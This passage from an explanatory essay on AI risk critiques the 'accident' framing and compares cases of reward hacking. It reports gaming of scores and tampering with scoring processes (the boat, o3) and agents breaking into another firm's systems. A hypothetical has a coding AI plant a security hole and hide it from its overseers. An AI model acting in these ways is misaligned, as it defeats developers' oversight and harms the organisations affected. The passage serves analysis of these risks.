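Passing the tests is therefore strong evidence against one danger but almost no evidence against the other. Researchers can also change what a model believes about its grader, as Højmark and colleagues did, or look at its internal activity, and both might reveal differences that ordinary behaviour doesn't. But anyone who makes the argument for catastrophe should say in advance which results would count against it, because otherwise both good and bad behaviour can seem to confirm it.

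### Critics of the accident category

Other critics think the accident framing is too narrow for reasons that have little to do with superintelligence. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) object to the common practice of dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse. They argue that both categories tend to focus on the last step before the harm, so the obvious remedy for an accident is to improve the "patience, competence or caution of an engineer".

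Their main example is the 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off. The engineers feared that a car that braked too readily would look bad next to competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the project. More capable engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure.

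Zwetsloot and Dafoe call this kind of risk structural. They compare it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. A technology can also contribute to disaster while working as intended. On one view of the First World War, which historians still debate, European railway timetables helped to cause the war because they forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely. Christiano's gradual catastrophe is partly structural, since companies and countries that slow down fall behind, so replacing one careless designer would change little.

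*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) uses the same crash to make a different point, that a safety mechanism can fail because people don't use it properly. Uber's managers could review how their test drivers behaved but rarely did, and US investigators blamed an "inadequate safety culture". In a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the driver could have overridden the automatic steering but had come to rely on it too much. The 2016 paper's trip wires could fail in the same way, because they help only if someone is watching and has the authority to stop the system.

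Raji and Dobbe also question the assumption that designers mean well. One of their examples is Netflix, which faced a lawsuit because it had exposed private viewing records in a competition to improve its recommendations. The competition was good for the company but harmed some of its customers. This is a problem for any definition of reward hacking or accidents based on the designer's intent. If a recommendation system makes people addicted and its owner is content with that, the harm counts as neither under such a definition.

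Their case studies cover safe exploration, side effects and oversight, so they don't show how often reward hacking in particular has social causes. Dobbe continued the criticism in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the International AI Safety Report.

Some people object that calling harm an "accident" excuses too much. In the discussion below *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one reader took the post to mean that much of the risk of human extinction could come from negligence, which is neither an accident nor deliberate misuse. Rohin Shah replied that people can call something an accident and still blame whoever deployed the product. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them. To Shah, "structural" sounded more like saying nobody in particular was at fault. The structural view helps explain why a company took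 a risk, but it shouldn't excuse the company from responsibility.

### Mistakes and misalignment

Google DeepMind's 2025 approach replaces the single category of accidents with several, including mistakes and misalignment. When a system causes harm its developer didn't intend, it has made a mistake if it didn't know its output would cause that harm, and it is misaligned if it did.

"Knowingly" is used unusually broadly here. A system counts as knowing the reason for its behaviour if that reason is in the system or its training process, even if the system can't put it into words. If an assistant jokes about death without knowing that the user is at a funeral, it has made a mistake, because the reason for the harm lies outside the system. But an assistant that flatters users because human raters preferred answers that agreed with them is misaligned, since that reason comes from its training.

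By this definition, the boat's circling would have been misalignment if it had harmed anyone, because the reward caused it. Shah and colleagues list specification gaming as a source of misalignment and cite the 2016 paper. Most of what that paper called reward hacking therefore no longer falls in the category closest to an ordinary accident.

Distinguishing mistakes from misalignment is useful because they need different remedies. Mistakes come from a lack of ability or information, so making a system more capable usually helps. Developers can also check its actions before it carries them out, or introduce it gradually. Shah and colleagues think it relatively implausible that a mistake alone would severely harm humanity, except perhaps in military use or if an AI invented something dangerous without realising it. Greater ability can make a misaligned system more dangerous, so they would treat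 it like an untrusted insider by monitoring it and limiting its access.

The disadvantage is that "knowingly" suggests that a boat with a badly designed reward is being dishonest. Whether a system understands that people object to its behaviour is a separate question, and the answer affects whether it will hide that behaviour.

Unlike the 2016 paper, Google DeepMind's approach describes how reward hacking might lead to a loss of control. In one scenario, an AI writes code and is rewarded for how many of its changes a company adopts. It learns to want its changes adopted, not to write good code. Because it seems to perform well, the company gives it more permissions and less oversight. The AI then adds a security hole that later lets it release code without anyone's approval, and it has a reason to hide this from its overseers.

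Such an outcome requires a flawed reward, a goal that generalises beyond the task, and the ability to plan. Shah and colleagues consider flawed rewards very common and expect planning to improve as capabilities grow. They are least sure whether training produces harmful long-term goals, which they rate anywhere from very unlikely to plausible. In 2025 they had not yet seen this happen.

### Four cases compared

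The table compares four cases with the premises that lead from reward hacking to takeover through tampering. "Not specified" means the 2016 paper describes the example too briefly to tell. The evidence about why o3 acted as it did comes partly from training checkpoints without safety training, so it applies only indirectly to the released model that METR tested. OpenAI's agents in July 2026 went further than o3 by breaking into another company's systems, but they did not gain lasting control either.

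| Premise | Boat | Robot that closes its eyes | Agent that alters its score sensor | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It scores highly against its designer's intent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It interferes with the process that scores it | No | Yes, but reversibly | Yes | Yes |
| It acts for the sake of reward | Habit is enough to explain it | Not specified | Not specified | Some evidence |
| It understands that people object | No | Not specified | Not specified | Yes, when asked |
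| It cares about reward beyond the current task | No | Not specified | Not specified | Not shown |
| It tries to prevent correction | No | Not specified | Not specified | Not shown |
| It can take lasting control from people | No | No | Not specified | No |
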